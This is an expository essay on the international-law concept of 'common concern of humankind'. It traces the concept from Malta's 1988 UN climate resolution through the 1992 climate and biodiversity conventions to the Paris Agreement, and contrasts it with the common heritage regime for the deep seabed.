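# Common concern of humankind: a softer legal category than common heritage

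## What common heritage and common concern mean in international law

States use the phrase "common concern of humankind" in treaties to mark a problem as the shared responsibility of all of them. The two environmental conventions of 1992 apply it to climate change and to the conservation of biological diversity, and it also appears in a handful of later treaties and UN resolutions. It does not imply that humankind owns the climate or the world's species, whereas an older phrase, "common heritage of mankind", does carry a claim of that kind. Common heritage is a legal status that states have applied above all to the deep seabed. Under it, no state may own an area or its resources, and all states are to share in the benefits.

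Common concern is the softer of the two categories, and lawyers disagree about how much legal effect it has, if any. This is partly because both 1992 conventions use the phrase in their preambles rather than in their operative provisions, the numbered articles that set out rights and duties.

### What binds a state

No world legislature exists, so states make most international law by agreeing to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for doing so. Under article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not performing the treaty. The convention calls a state a "party" once it has agreed to be bound and the treaty has taken effect for it. Any other state is a "third State", and the treaty creates no duties for it without its consent.

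Custom is the other main source of international law, and it can bind states that have signed no treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, describes it as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law" in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. The UN General Assembly annexed those conclusions to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). Under the conclusions, a customary rule exists only if states generally follow a practice and do so with a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. A state that objects clearly and persistently while the rule is forming is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting.

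A treaty rule can become custom if states generally follow it and accept it as law outside the treaty. But under the conclusions, a rule's appearance in several treaties does not necessarily show that it has become custom. This matters for common concern because a phrase can be repeated in treaties for decades without binding anyone outside them.

"Soft law" usually refers to texts that states adopt without making them binding, such as General Assembly resolutions, declarations and codes of conduct. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it may serve as evidence of custom or help it develop. Soft law can also lead to a binding treaty. Dupuy and Viñuales (2021), in *International Environmental Law*, a standard textbook, trace the 1998 Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and pesticides to two non-binding texts from the 1980s, a code of conduct on pesticides and guidelines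 on information about traded chemicals. The convention requires exporting states to make their exporters respect an importing country's decision about a listed product.

A phrase in a treaty's preamble is awkward to classify because the treaty is hard law, but its preamble normally creates no duties.

### What a preamble does

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the general rule on interpretation, requires a reader to take a treaty's terms in good faith and in context, and its second paragraph counts the preamble as part of that context. Lawyers seldom dispute this. The legal adviser of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has consistently treated the preambles of ILO conventions as non-binding but relevant to interpretation, according to the ILO's *Binding force and interpretative value*.

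A preamble can be the reason for choosing one reading of an article over another. In 1998, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization relied on the mention of sustainable development in the WTO agreement's preamble to read "natural resources", in an exception to the trade rules, as a term whose meaning evolves. Mbengue (2008), in *The Notion of Preamble*, adds that a preamble can guide the reading of the articles only if its wording is precise enough. That is a problem for a phrase as broad as "common concern of humankind".

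Mbengue says that preambles are generally not binding, with exceptions. In 1952 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court for disputes between states, treated as binding a principle of equal economic treatment in Morocco that appeared in the preamble of a 1906 treaty. But that principle was already established before the treaty. In Mbengue's other examples, an article of the same treaty repeats the preamble's statement, or the preamble restates a customary rule. In most of these cases, the binding force comes from a source other than the preamble.

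The exact weight of preambles is not fully settled. Hulme (2016), in *Preambles in Treaty Interpretation*, examined the American debate over New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in which experienced foreign-policy figures took opposite extreme positions on this question. Hulme concluded that neither extreme matched the Vienna Convention or the practice of international tribunals.

### Common heritage and the deep seabed

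Before anyone could mine the deep ocean floor, the law of the high seas rested on free use. Kiss (1985), in *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, separated two ideas that people often confuse. The sea itself belongs to everybody, and no state can appropriate it. The fish in it belong to nobody until a fisherman catches them and becomes their owner. If the rule for fish applied to seabed minerals, the countries with the machinery to mine them would take them all. In 1967, Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, invited the General Assembly to proclaim the deep seabed a common heritage of mankind instead.

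States wrote the idea into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, in a section on the *Principles Governing the Area*. "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Article 136 is a single sentence declaring the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The articles after it do the work:

- Under article 137 no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, no state, company or person may appropriate any of it, and other states may not recognise an attempt to do so. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Anyone who wants the minerals must go through the convention and the Authority's rules.
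- Under article 140 activities in the Area must benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states, and the Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the economic benefits.
- Under article 141 the Area is open to all states for exclusively peaceful purposes.

States must also ensure that their own companies follow the rules. Under Article 139, a state is not liable for a company it has sponsored if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance. This due diligence standard requires the measures a careful state would take, but not that they succeed.

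These articles provide for non-appropriation, international management, peaceful use and benefit-sharing, the four elements that *Forget Me Not* (Lothian, 2021) lists as the general understanding of common heritage. Lothian also notes that no concise or fully agreed definition exists and that benefit-sharing has always been the most controversial element, particularly among developed states. Dupuy and Viñuales recount that this dispute kept the whole convention from entering into force for over a decade, until a 1994 agreement weakened the seabed mining rules to meet the concerns of industrialised countries.

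Common heritage status has had less effect outside the seabed. The Moon Treaty of 1979 declares the Moon common heritage, but the states most active in space have not ratified it. A 1997 declaration calls the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and does not establish joint management.

### Common concern beside it

According to De Lucia (2016), in *Climate change and the Arctic as a common concern*, common heritage refers to a material or geographical thing, while common concern refers to processes, goals or interests. On this view, the warming that melts the Arctic is a common concern, but the Arctic itself is not. Much of what causes warming happens inside states' borders, in power stations and cleared forests, so a rule about areas beyond national jurisdiction would not cover it.

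According to De Lucia, calling an issue a common concern mainly takes it out of the exclusive domain of the state where it arises and gives other states a legitimate stake in it. This does not by itself create a specific regime. Dupuy and Viñuales likewise find that each state may continue to exploit a resource of common concern individually, subject to requirements that vary by treaty and centre on cooperation, access and protection.

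Lothian points out that no one has fully defined common concern. The closest her article comes to a definition is a set of characteristics from the legal scholar Friedrich Soltau: the interests at stake go beyond those of individual states and touch values of global significance, the threats are grave and potentially irreversible, and protection requires collective action. These characteristics help in deciding which problems qualify, but give very little help with what a state must then do.

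Most of the evidence suggests that common concern has not become customary law, which makes it matter more that the phrase appears in preambles. Brunnée (2007), in *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern*, found that all three concepts had shaped treaty regimes more than customary law. *The Concept of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (2025), a Turkish law article, concludes that it is still hard to call common concern a customary rule. Lothian, who favours the concept and treats it as a principle of environmental law, concedes that opinion on its customary status remains divided.

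The table compares the two, with the deep seabed as the example of common heritage.

| | Common heritage of mankind (deep seabed) | Common concern of humankind |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | A place, its minerals and the benefits from them | Responsibility for a problem |
| Who owns it? | No state; rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole | The phrase changes nothing; states keep their rights over their own resources |
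| Who administers it? | The International Seabed Authority | States, through whatever institutions the particular treaty creates |
| Does it reach problems inside a state's territory? | No, only the seabed beyond national jurisdiction | Yes |
| What must a state do? | Make no claims, mine only under the common rules, supervise its companies | Whatever the treaty's articles require, typically some cooperation and some action at home |

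Obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all") are duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice (1970) distinguished them from duties owed to another state, such as those concerning the treatment of that state's nationals, in the *Barcelona Traction* case. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. For an ordinary obligation, only the state to which it is owed can bring a claim, but every state has a legal interest in the protection of the rights behind *erga omnes* obligations because those rights are so important. The Court's examples were the bans on aggression and genocide, and basic human rights such as protection from slavery and racial discrimination. A narrower category, *erga omnes partes*, covers duties that a state owes to all the other parties to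 a treaty, so that any party may object to a breach. The Court described duties towards the whole community as "the concern of all States", which sounds close to common concern, but the resemblance is partly verbal. In 1966, in a case about South Africa's rule over South West Africa, the same court had held that all states may have an interest in a humanitarian matter without having a legal interest in it. Calling a problem everyone's concern therefore leaves open whether anyone owes a duty about it, and to whom.

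### Two senses of "softer", and a test

People who call common concern softer than common heritage may mean that its duties are weaker. A seabed miner must follow the International Seabed Authority's rules, while a common concern may appear only in a treaty's preamble. Or they may mean that common concern makes no claim on property or sovereignty, so that forests and coal stay under their present ownership. These two kinds of softness are easy to confuse, but one can exist without the other. States could agree on a strict, binding emissions limit for every country without changing who owns any coal. Conversely, the genome declaration uses the language of heritage but imposes no duty of joint management. The absence of a claim on property also helps explain why governments accepted the phrase "common concern". According to Lothian, negotiators in the biodiversity talks replaced "heritage"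 with "concern" to avoid suggesting that resources or benefits would be shared out.

Neither sense settles what the words achieve in a given case. For that the useful question is a counterfactual one: **what could a state do, or what could others make it do, because of these words, that would not be possible without them?**

The effect of a common concern clause has to be judged against existing law. States have a general duty to cooperate whether or not a treaty mentions common concern. It is a duty of conduct, which requires the efforts one could expect of a state acting in good faith. At its most basic, in Dupuy and Viñuales's account, it means notifying and consulting the states that an activity may affect. The duty can be stricter where a treaty sets up a procedure. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that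 a state may not authorise the planned work while the cooperation procedure is still running. Customary law also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. A common concern clause therefore adds little if it yields only a general call to cooperate, or a duty that a numbered article of the treaty would impose anyway.

The phrase "common concern" would have legal effect if, for example, a court read a treaty article more broadly because the preamble included it, or if it gave a state that had suffered no injury of its own the right to bring a claim. A state might also rely on the phrase to defend a trade restriction that would otherwise be unlawful. Political effects are harder to establish. The phrase may make it difficult for a government to dismiss criticism as interference in its internal affairs, or persuade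 it to sign a treaty it would have refused under the heading of common heritage. Evidence of these effects lies more in negotiating records and in what governments did afterwards than in judgments.

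## Malta's 1988 proposal on the climate

The phrase "common concern of mankind" entered climate diplomacy in the autumn of 1988, in a resolution that Malta brought to the UN General Assembly. Malta's first and revised drafts both contain "common concern", in the same sentence of the same paragraph. The usual account, however, is that Malta wanted the Assembly to declare the climate a common heritage of mankind, other governments objected, and "heritage" became "concern" in the negotiation. *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate* (Kirgis 1990) gives roughly this account and cites the two drafts as evidence. The campaign group Common Home of Humanity goes further and writes of the "rejection" of Malta's proposal.

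### Pardo's precedent and Attard's idea

Malta modelled its proposal on an earlier one of its own, which Arvid Pardo made in a speech on the deep seabed on 1 November 1967. Kiss recounts that Pardo wanted states to set up a regime of close cooperation for the seabed first, which left room for other subjects later. A declaration of principles followed in 1970 and the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982. Pardo may not have been the first to suggest the idea. Wolfrum (1983), in *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, mentions that an Ambassador Cocca had raised it some months earlier in the UN's Outer Space Committee, but Wolfrum thought the question of who came first was of little importance. Malta regarded the doctrine as its own contribution to the UN.

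The climate initiative began with David Attard, a professor of international law at the University of Malta. In August 1988 he wrote in *The Times* of London that the world needed a global strategy to protect the climate (Borg 2009, *Commemorating the 1988 Maltese Initiative on Global Climate Change*). Attard (1992) recounts in *Global Climate Change* that he met the prime minister, Edward Fenech Adami, on 12 August, and that ten days later the government agreed to go to the UN. By then it had missed the deadline for new agenda items, so it had to persuade the General Assembly that the matter was urgent and important. Some delegations wondered who was really behind the proposal. When Malta's foreign minister, Vincent Tabone, introduced the item, he reminded the Assembly that Pardo had faced the same suspicion in 1967.

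### From the letter to the first draft

Malta made its request in a letter dated 9 September 1988. The UN catalogue lists the letter as *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988) and gives the proposed item's title as "Declaration proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". A declaration has no higher formal rank than any other Assembly resolution, but Kirgis explains that the UN reserves the name for solemn statements of especially important principles.

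The word "declaration" was dropped first. When the Assembly put the item on its agenda on 23 September, the title had become "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind", according to the Second Committee's report to the UN General Assembly (1988). (The Second Committee handles economic and environmental questions.) In October, in a general speech that a colleague read out for him, Tabone still used the old title, but he also described human influence on the climate as "the concern of the human race as a whole".

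Tabone introduced the item in person on 24 October, and the UN General Assembly's *Provisional verbatim record of the 35th meeting* (1988) contains the official text of his speech. He told the Assembly that climate change was "a common concern of mankind" and that this was "a corollary of the common heritage doctrine". He presented Malta's proposal as an elaboration of that doctrine for a new area. He conceded that the doctrine had a large proprietary and economic side when applied to the seabed and the Moon, whereas with the climate there was no direct economic gain to share, only survival.

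Malta's first draft resolution, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (UN General Assembly, 1988), followed two days later. In its first numbered paragraph, the Assembly would recognise that climate change "is a common concern of mankind", because climate is a condition of life on earth. The word "heritage" appears only as part of the agenda item's name, in the title, in an opening recital thanking Malta for proposing the item, and in the last paragraph, which would have put the item on the next year's agenda. The draft never declares the climate itself to be common heritage, so adopting it word for word would not have given the climate the legal status of the seabed.

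In a weaker version of the usual story, Malta may have adjusted its wording in private after sounding out other governments. It asked for a heritage declaration on 9 September but did not propose one on 26 October, and Borg mentions intense consultations before it presented the draft. Climate Home News' *Time capsule* (2018) reports that about a dozen other countries spoke on 24 October and that there was mild disagreement over the legal framing, but Tabone was already using the new phrase by that date.

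Maltese accounts give little support to the idea that Malta retreated to "common concern" under pressure. Attard and Fenech Adami themselves insisted on the term, according to The Shift News' *Self-regulation is destined to fail, we need an international regime* (2021), and Borg writes that Attard worked out its legal elements in 1988 with Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). But in Id-Dritt (1989), the journal of Malta's law students, Attard quotes Tolba as saying that he had left New York for Nairobi when he began to hear that common heritage was evolving into something new, and that the news scared him. That reaction seems hard to reconcile with Tolba having helped develop the concept. Most of the people and institutions that tell this story share in the credit, so the dated drafts are better evidence than the recollections.

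### What the negotiation changed

Malta introduced its draft in the Second Committee on 2 November 1988. After informal consultations it produced a revised text, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*, dated 18 November. The committee adopted this text without a vote on 23 November. Nineteen states had joined Malta as sponsors, among them Australia, Canada, India and the United Kingdom. The United States, which had not, made a statement after the adoption, as did Egypt. On 6 December the UN General Assembly adopted the text, also without a vote, as resolution 43/53 under the same title.

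| | Draft of 26 October | Revision of 18 November, kept in resolution 43/53 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind" | "Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind" |
| Status of climate change (paragraph 1) | "a common concern of mankind" | The same |
| Need for action (paragraph 2) | "urgent action must be taken" | "necessary and timely action should be taken" |
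| Economic and social consequences | "severe" | "potentially severe" |
| Climate and development | "a major challenge to sustainable development" | "an impact on development" |
| Time allowed for a review | "possibly within the next eighteen months" | "as soon as possible" |
| A treaty | Elements for "possible inclusion" in a future convention | Elements for inclusion in a "possible future" convention |

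The phrase "present and future generations" replaced "heritage" in the title, and "concern" was not a substitute for any earlier wording. The final resolution still includes the old title in the recital that welcomes Malta's initiative, but its last paragraph refers only to "this question" when placing the item on the Assembly's next agenda.

Most of the bargaining seems to have been about how certain and how urgent the Assembly should sound. The negotiators removed both of the first draft's references to urgency. The first draft also named carbon dioxide, while the revision mentions only "greenhouse" gases and adds a recital on the need for more research into all sources and causes of climate change. Moving the word "possible", as shown in the last row of the table, was a small change, but it made the convention itself only a possibility.

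Some changes weakened the text, but others strengthened it. In the first draft, the Assembly would have welcomed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had just set up to assess the science. In the revision, the Assembly endorsed the panel and described its job as including "realistic response strategies" as well as scientific assessment. The revision also mentioned strengthening existing treaties as part of their review.

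### Why heritage fitted the climate badly

The seabed rules determine who may take the minerals and who shares the proceeds. The climate is not a place or a stock of resources, so no one can claim it or divide it.

Common heritage also fit the climate poorly because the damage starts within states. Malta's prime minister told the Assembly in 1989 that common heritage had begun with goods that were "not on anybody's table" because they lay beyond national jurisdiction. Coal, oil and forests lie within it, and Attard pointed out in Id-Dritt that any international rule on burning fossil fuels would therefore depend on national enforcement. Borg gives the domestic origin of emissions as Attard's reason for proposing "common concern". In 1989 Malta also applied "common concern" to the degradation of areas that belong to no state. Common heritage would have suited those areas as resources, but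 Malta was describing damage to them.

There were political reasons too, although the evidence for them is thinner. Kirgis wrote that states "presumably" wanted to stay out of the quarrel over common heritage that had begun with the seabed and outer space, but he did not name a state that objected to the term. A meeting of legal experts that Canada hosted in Ottawa in February 1989 makes his guess more plausible. Canada pressed for a broad convention on the atmosphere, and according to Id-Dritt, several participants resisted because they feared a negotiation as long as the one on the law of the sea.

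Developing states had more at stake. Attard reports that they were reluctant to limit carbon dioxide because it would hold back their growth, and that they did not see why countries that had already developed and polluted should ask this of them. They also wanted compensation for measures that hindered their development. Common heritage would have added a worry about control, because if the climate belonged to mankind, other governments might claim a say over a country's forests and fuels, and perhaps a share of what they earned. Tabone seems to have addressed this in his speech, where he said that each state could use the climate within its own territory as a natural resource for its development, so long as it did not abuse it at mankind's expense.

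Fear for economic growth does not really distinguish the two phrases, since states can agree to costly emission limits under either. Tolba found "common concern" harder to accept than "common heritage" because he took it to mean that everyone could interfere in everyone else's affairs. Fenech Adami hoped for much the same thing. In his analysis of the resolution, he described the concept as the ground for a new legal principle that would let the international community concern itself with harmful activities inside a state's frontiers. "Common concern" was therefore softer than "common heritage" on property, but potentially more demanding on sovereignty.

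### What the resolution set in motion

Kirgis called the resolution "ultrasoft law" because paragraph 1 is not even worded as a rule of conduct. He nevertheless argued that if climate change is everyone's concern, then whatever duties states have about it are obligations *erga omnes*, and any state may complain of a breach without showing that it has suffered special harm. His argument was partly practical, since by the time one country can prove unusual damage to itself, the harm to everyone else may have grown enormously. He also warned that a state entitled to object from the start may be taken to have acquiesced if it says nothing.

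The weak point is the phrase "whatever duties states have", because paragraph 1 does not supply any. Kirgis knew of the 1966 South West Africa judgment but thought it no obstacle, because the international community had not explicitly defined that matter as a common concern. His argument relies heavily on one sentence in a non-binding text. Attard was more cautious, though he had every reason to claim a triumph. In Id-Dritt he asked whether a state could still treat agreed climate measures as its own domestic business, and he judged it premature to say that climate change had left the domain reserved to states. The scientific controversy would have to be settled first, and then the question of who would pay.

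The practical consequences came from paragraph 10 of the resolution, in which the Assembly asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to start a comprehensive review, through the IPCC, of the science, the social and economic impact, possible responses, existing legal instruments, and elements for a possible convention. The panel had held its first session in November, while delegates in New York were still negotiating. Because the Assembly's request also covered law and policy, the panel's third working group, on response strategies, took up the legal questions. In 1989 UNEP's governing council asked for preparations for treaty talks to begin, and in December 1990 the Assembly set up a negotiating committee.

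Attard credited the resolution with a "catalytic effect" on UNEP. It may have had one, but a conference in Toronto had already called for new atmospheric law in June 1988, and Canada was working towards a treaty of its own design. The Assembly could also have written paragraph 10 without paragraph 1. The words "common concern" therefore deserve little of the credit for the negotiations, but they gave governments a formula to repeat. It appeared in the Hague Declaration of March 1989 and in a declaration at Noordwijk in the Netherlands that November. Commonwealth leaders applied it to threats to the environment in general. Its meaning was still unsettled in December 1990, when UNEP brought legal experts to Malta to examine it. Attard (1991) edited the papers from that meeting as *The Meeting of the Group of Legal Experts*.

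The General Assembly put the phrase "common concern" in paragraph 1 of its 1988 climate resolution, but moved it to the preamble in the resolution of December 1989. Malta's outline for a climate convention, which Attard reproduced in Id-Dritt, put it in the substantive text, next to a duty not to cause climate change. The outline also provided for binding settlement of disputes, with the International Court of Justice as one route, so a court would have had an article to interpret. The governments that negotiated the 1992 climate convention put the phrase in the preamble.

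## The climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992

At the Rio "Earth Summit" in June 1992, governments opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature. Both are framework conventions that set general aims and institutions and leave most detailed duties to later agreements. Each uses the phrase "common concern of humankind" once, in its preamble, whereas the 1988 resolution used "mankind". The two preambles apply the phrase to different things, and in the biodiversity talks the choice of words was part of an argument over who controls genetic material.

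### The two preambles

The climate convention (United Nations, 1992) opens by describing "change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects" as a common concern of humankind. The 1988 resolution named only climate change, so the adverse effects are an addition. Article 1 defines them as changes in the physical environment or in living things that do significant harm to ecosystems, economies or human health and welfare. The flooding of an island is therefore part of the common concern, along with the emissions that contributed to it. The Turkish scholar Kayhan (2018), in *Uluslararası Hukukta İnsanlığın Ortak Kaygısı Kavramı*, argues that only the consequences of climate change are the common concern, and not the change itself, which is hard to reconcile with the convention's wording because it names both.

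The phrase appears in the third recital of the biodiversity convention, after two recitals on the value of biological diversity. The parties affirm that "the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind" (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). Unlike the climate recital, which is about damage, this one is about the work of keeping species and ecosystems in existence.

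The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity describes the conservation of biological diversity, but not biological resources, as a common concern. Article 2 defines biological diversity as the variability among living organisms, and biological resources as genes, organisms and populations with actual or potential use or value for humanity. In the next two recitals of the preamble, the parties reaffirm that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources, and that states are responsible for conserving their own diversity and using their resources sustainably. If a medicinal plant grows in only one country, its survival is a common concern, but that country still decides who may collect it and on what terms.

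The climate convention does not make the atmosphere common property either. Its preamble recalls that states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility not to damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. It then reaffirms state sovereignty in climate cooperation.

Sovereignty has a stronger position in the biodiversity convention. Article 3 repeats the right of states to exploit their own resources, and article 15 lets national governments decide on access to genetic resources. None of the numbered articles refers to common concern.

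### How "heritage" left the biodiversity drafts

UNEP's expert group on a biodiversity treaty first met in Geneva in November 1988, while delegates in New York were rewriting Malta's climate resolution. By 1990 the group was working from a list of draft elements attached to a note by Tolba. The list described biological diversity as a heritage of mankind under "fundamental principles", and its outline of the preamble described the conservation and sustainable use of that diversity as a common responsibility of all mankind. The heritage claim therefore applied to biological diversity itself rather than to its conservation and use, and it appeared in a chapter that could have become an article of the treaty.

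Experts from 78 countries discussed the list in July 1990. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1990), many of them asked the group to avoid "common heritage" and to write of a common interest, responsibility or concern instead. They were not persuaded when one participant pointed out that many of their countries had ratified the World Heritage Convention, which protects cultural and natural sites and uses the same language. In September, UNEP circulated the list again, with all the proposed changes marked, as *Elements for Possible Inclusion in a Global Framework Legal Instrument* (1990). The proposals would strike "heritage of mankind" from the principles and replace "responsibility" in the preamble with "concern" or "interest".

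The objection to common heritage was mainly about access to biological material. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1991) lists the statements that governments submitted at the Nairobi session in November 1990. Malaysia refused to accept "the principle of common heritage, and hence free access to biomaterial", and wanted users to pay. Brazil wanted access to depend on mutual agreements. India wanted access to its biological material to be given in return for a share of the profits and for the products and technologies that others made from it.

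Their worry is easier to understand in light of the trade talks then under way. A consultant had told the July meeting that he expected the talks to strengthen intellectual property rights and make biotechnology more expensive for developing countries. Under a heritage rule, a poor country might have had to open its forests to foreign collectors and then buy back the patented results.

The table shows which wording delegations preferred for the first of the fundamental principles.

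| Preferred wording | Delegations |
|---|---|
| "Concern" | Bahamas, Chad, Finland, the Gambia, India, Malaysia, United States |
| "Common interest" | Brazil, Venezuela |
| Either "interest" or "concern" | Argentina and Colombia |
| "Common responsibility" | Germany, Senegal, Syria, Tanzania |
| Both "concern" and "responsibility" | Nigeria |

None of these delegations asked to keep "heritage", and the United States agreed with India and Malaysia on this point. They disagreed over "responsibility". India preferred "concern", while Senegal preferred "responsibility" because it thought "common concern" did not stress the international community's responsibility for conservation. Argentina and Colombia accepted "interest" or "concern" for biological diversity itself, but considered its conservation a common "responsibility". The negotiators still chose the weaker word, "concern", for conservation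 in the 1992 preamble.

The final recital also dropped sustainable use, which the September draft had included. It covers only conservation, although the convention's objectives also include sustainable use and the sharing of benefits from genetic resources. Whatever the reason, the change left the commercially valuable part of the subject outside the common concern.

Lothian's explanation, that negotiators dropped "heritage" to avoid any hint of sharing out resources, fits these drafts well, but it omits that "concern" also replaced "responsibility". That change complicates the common summary that the phrase shares responsibilities and not resources. The summary is right about resources. Under article 15, a collector needs the prior informed consent of the country providing the genetic material, unless that country decides otherwise, and the parties are to share the benefits with that country.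 On the deep seabed, by contrast, the benefits are for mankind as a whole. The summary is less secure about responsibilities, because the recital that uses the word "responsible" makes each state responsible for its own biological diversity.

### The expert meeting in Malta

About three weeks after the Nairobi session, from 13 to 15 December 1990, UNEP's group of legal experts met at the University of Malta to examine what "common concern" meant in law. Annexes fill more than half of the 83-page volume that Attard edited from the meeting. They include notes by Tolba and the UNEP secretariat, extracts from decisions of the International Court of Justice, three General Assembly resolutions on the climate, and passages from political declarations of 1989 and 1990, but no treaties. States had so far used the phrase almost entirely in non-binding texts.

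Kayhan reports that a 1991 information note from this work found that common concern did not yet have a clear meaning for rights and responsibilities. Governments still put the phrase into the climate and biodiversity conventions the following year. The uncertainty may have helped, since governments could sign whether they feared interference or hoped for it.

The meeting could not have been the source of the wording used in the biodiversity negotiations, because delegates had already proposed it in July. But the meeting came just before the climate talks, for which the General Assembly set up a negotiating committee on 21 December.

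### What the articles require

The duties and institutions are in the numbered articles, and the two conventions resemble each other closely here.

| | Climate convention | Biodiversity convention |
|---|---|---|
| Action at home | All parties keep emission inventories and run national programmes; developed countries also adopt policies to limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels | All parties draw up national strategies, protect areas and species and assess the impact of projects, mostly "as far as possible and as appropriate" |
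| Reporting | Every party reports its emissions and the steps it has taken (article 12) | Every party reports its measures and how well they work (article 26) |
| Conference of the parties | Normally meets every year, reviews implementation and makes recommendations (article 7) | Reviews implementation and may adopt protocols (article 23) |
| Finance | Developed countries pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra cost of other measures (articles 4 and 11) | Developed countries pay the agreed extra cost to developing countries of carrying out the convention (articles 20 and 21) |
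| Disputes | A court or arbitrator can decide only if both sides have accepted this; otherwise conciliation (article 14) | The same (article 27) |

A conference of the parties is the regular meeting where a treaty's members review how the treaty is working and decide what to do next. The conference cannot fine a state or take control of its power stations. The provisions on disputes are also weaker than the binding settlement proposed in Malta's outline for a climate convention.

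The climate convention divides the work among states through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share responsibility for the problem, but how much depends on what they have contributed to it and what they can afford. According to the preamble, developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, while emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low. Under Article 3, developed countries should therefore take the lead.

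Article 4 applies the principle by setting separate lists of commitments for different groups of countries, and the reporting deadlines also differ by group. Developed countries had to send a first report within six months of the convention's entry into force for them. Most developing countries had three years from that point or from the arrival of funding, and the least developed could report when they chose.

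The biodiversity convention does not use the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", although France had suggested a very similar one in November 1990, a responsibility "shared but different for each State". It reaches a similar result through a paragraph that is nearly the same in both conventions, under which how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised finance and technology. A developing country criticised for cutting down a forest can therefore reply that the funds have not arrived, and its critics cannot answer that by invoking "common concern".

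### Whether the phrase produced the duties

No article of either convention refers back to the common concern recital. In the climate preamble, common concern appears in the first recital, but a later recital bases its call for "the widest possible cooperation by all countries" on the global nature of climate change, without mentioning common concern.

The biodiversity records also show where the financial articles came from. In February 1990, when "heritage" was still in the draft, the expert group had already agreed that those who gained most from biological diversity should contribute equitably to conserving it. At the July session, the group repeated that a treaty without firm funding commitments would be meaningless. One consultant put the additional cost of the most urgent conservation at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Another estimated existing aid for it at $228 million.

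The Amazon countries at the meeting, together with Mexico and Uruguay, argued that there was little point in negotiating a treaty that ignored their main concerns. They said it had to cover joint development of biotechnology, access to scientific information and sustainable economic use of biodiversity, and include a fair financing system run by the parties themselves. India asked in November for "new and additional funding" from developed countries, and in article 20 those countries promise "new and additional financial resources". Delegates also had a model for a fund in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, concluded in 1987, before the General Assembly had called anything a common concern of mankind.

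A counterargument is that the phrase "common concern" gave developing countries a good case for finance, since it seems unfair for Brazil to pay the whole cost of conserving a forest if its conservation is everyone's concern. India and Malaysia, which both insisted on payment, also both chose "concern". But developing countries had other arguments for payment. Malaysia relied on the principle that the user pays, and Brazil described conservation as a service that others should pay for.

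Brunnée's *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern* gives the idea more credit, arguing that treaty regimes have turned collective concerns into institutions where states can adjust their commitments over time, with compliance procedures that states use and that reflect a collective interest in protection. This describes the climate and biodiversity regimes quite well, but it is evidence that states acted on a shared problem, which they could have done under another name. On the available record, the phrase did not produce the duties it introduced.

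### The phrase in the Paris Agreement

The *Paris Agreement* (2015), a treaty under the climate convention, repeats the phrase, again in the preamble. It no longer mentions adverse effects, and the parties acknowledge only that climate change is a common concern of humankind. The phrase also moves from the first recital to the eleventh, after recitals on poverty, food security and decent work.

The Paris Agreement now links the common concern of humankind to human rights. Under the full sentence, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Eleventh preambular paragraph of the Paris Agreement*, parties acting on climate change should "respect, promote and consider their respective obligations" on human rights, health, the rights of indigenous peoples, migrants and children, gender equality and several other matters. It is unusual for a recital to tell states how to behave in this way. But "should" is weaker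 than the "shall" of a binding article, and a state's "respective obligations" are the ones it already has.

A week before the negotiation ended, UNFCCC's *Draft climate agreement adopted by 195 countries* (2015), dated 5 December, still included human rights in the operative provisions. The final agreement mentions them only in the preamble, in the same sentence as common concern. This suggests that governments used the preamble for statements they were unwilling to accept as articles.

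However, the 2015 sentence covers more than the changing climate and the damage it does, which were the concern in 1992. It also covers how a government treats people while responding to climate change, for example when it moves an indigenous community off the land to build a hydroelectric dam.

### Whether other states gain a say

On the sceptical reading, both preambles describe a problem and create no duty. In the biodiversity talks in July 1990, several delegates asked to drop "duty", "obligation" and "responsibility" from the chapter on general obligations because these terms have an explicit legal meaning, but nobody seems to have raised that objection to "concern".

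The other language versions of the climate convention also support the sceptics' reading. In English, a "concern" can be a worry or a matter that is somebody's business, and the idea that common concern lets states look into each other's affairs relies on the second meaning. Kayhan compared the official texts and found *préoccupation* in French, *preocupación* in Spanish and a word for anxiety in Arabic, all of which mean worry. Turkey's official translation of the biodiversity convention uses the Turkish word for "problem", while its translation of the climate convention uses the word for "worry".

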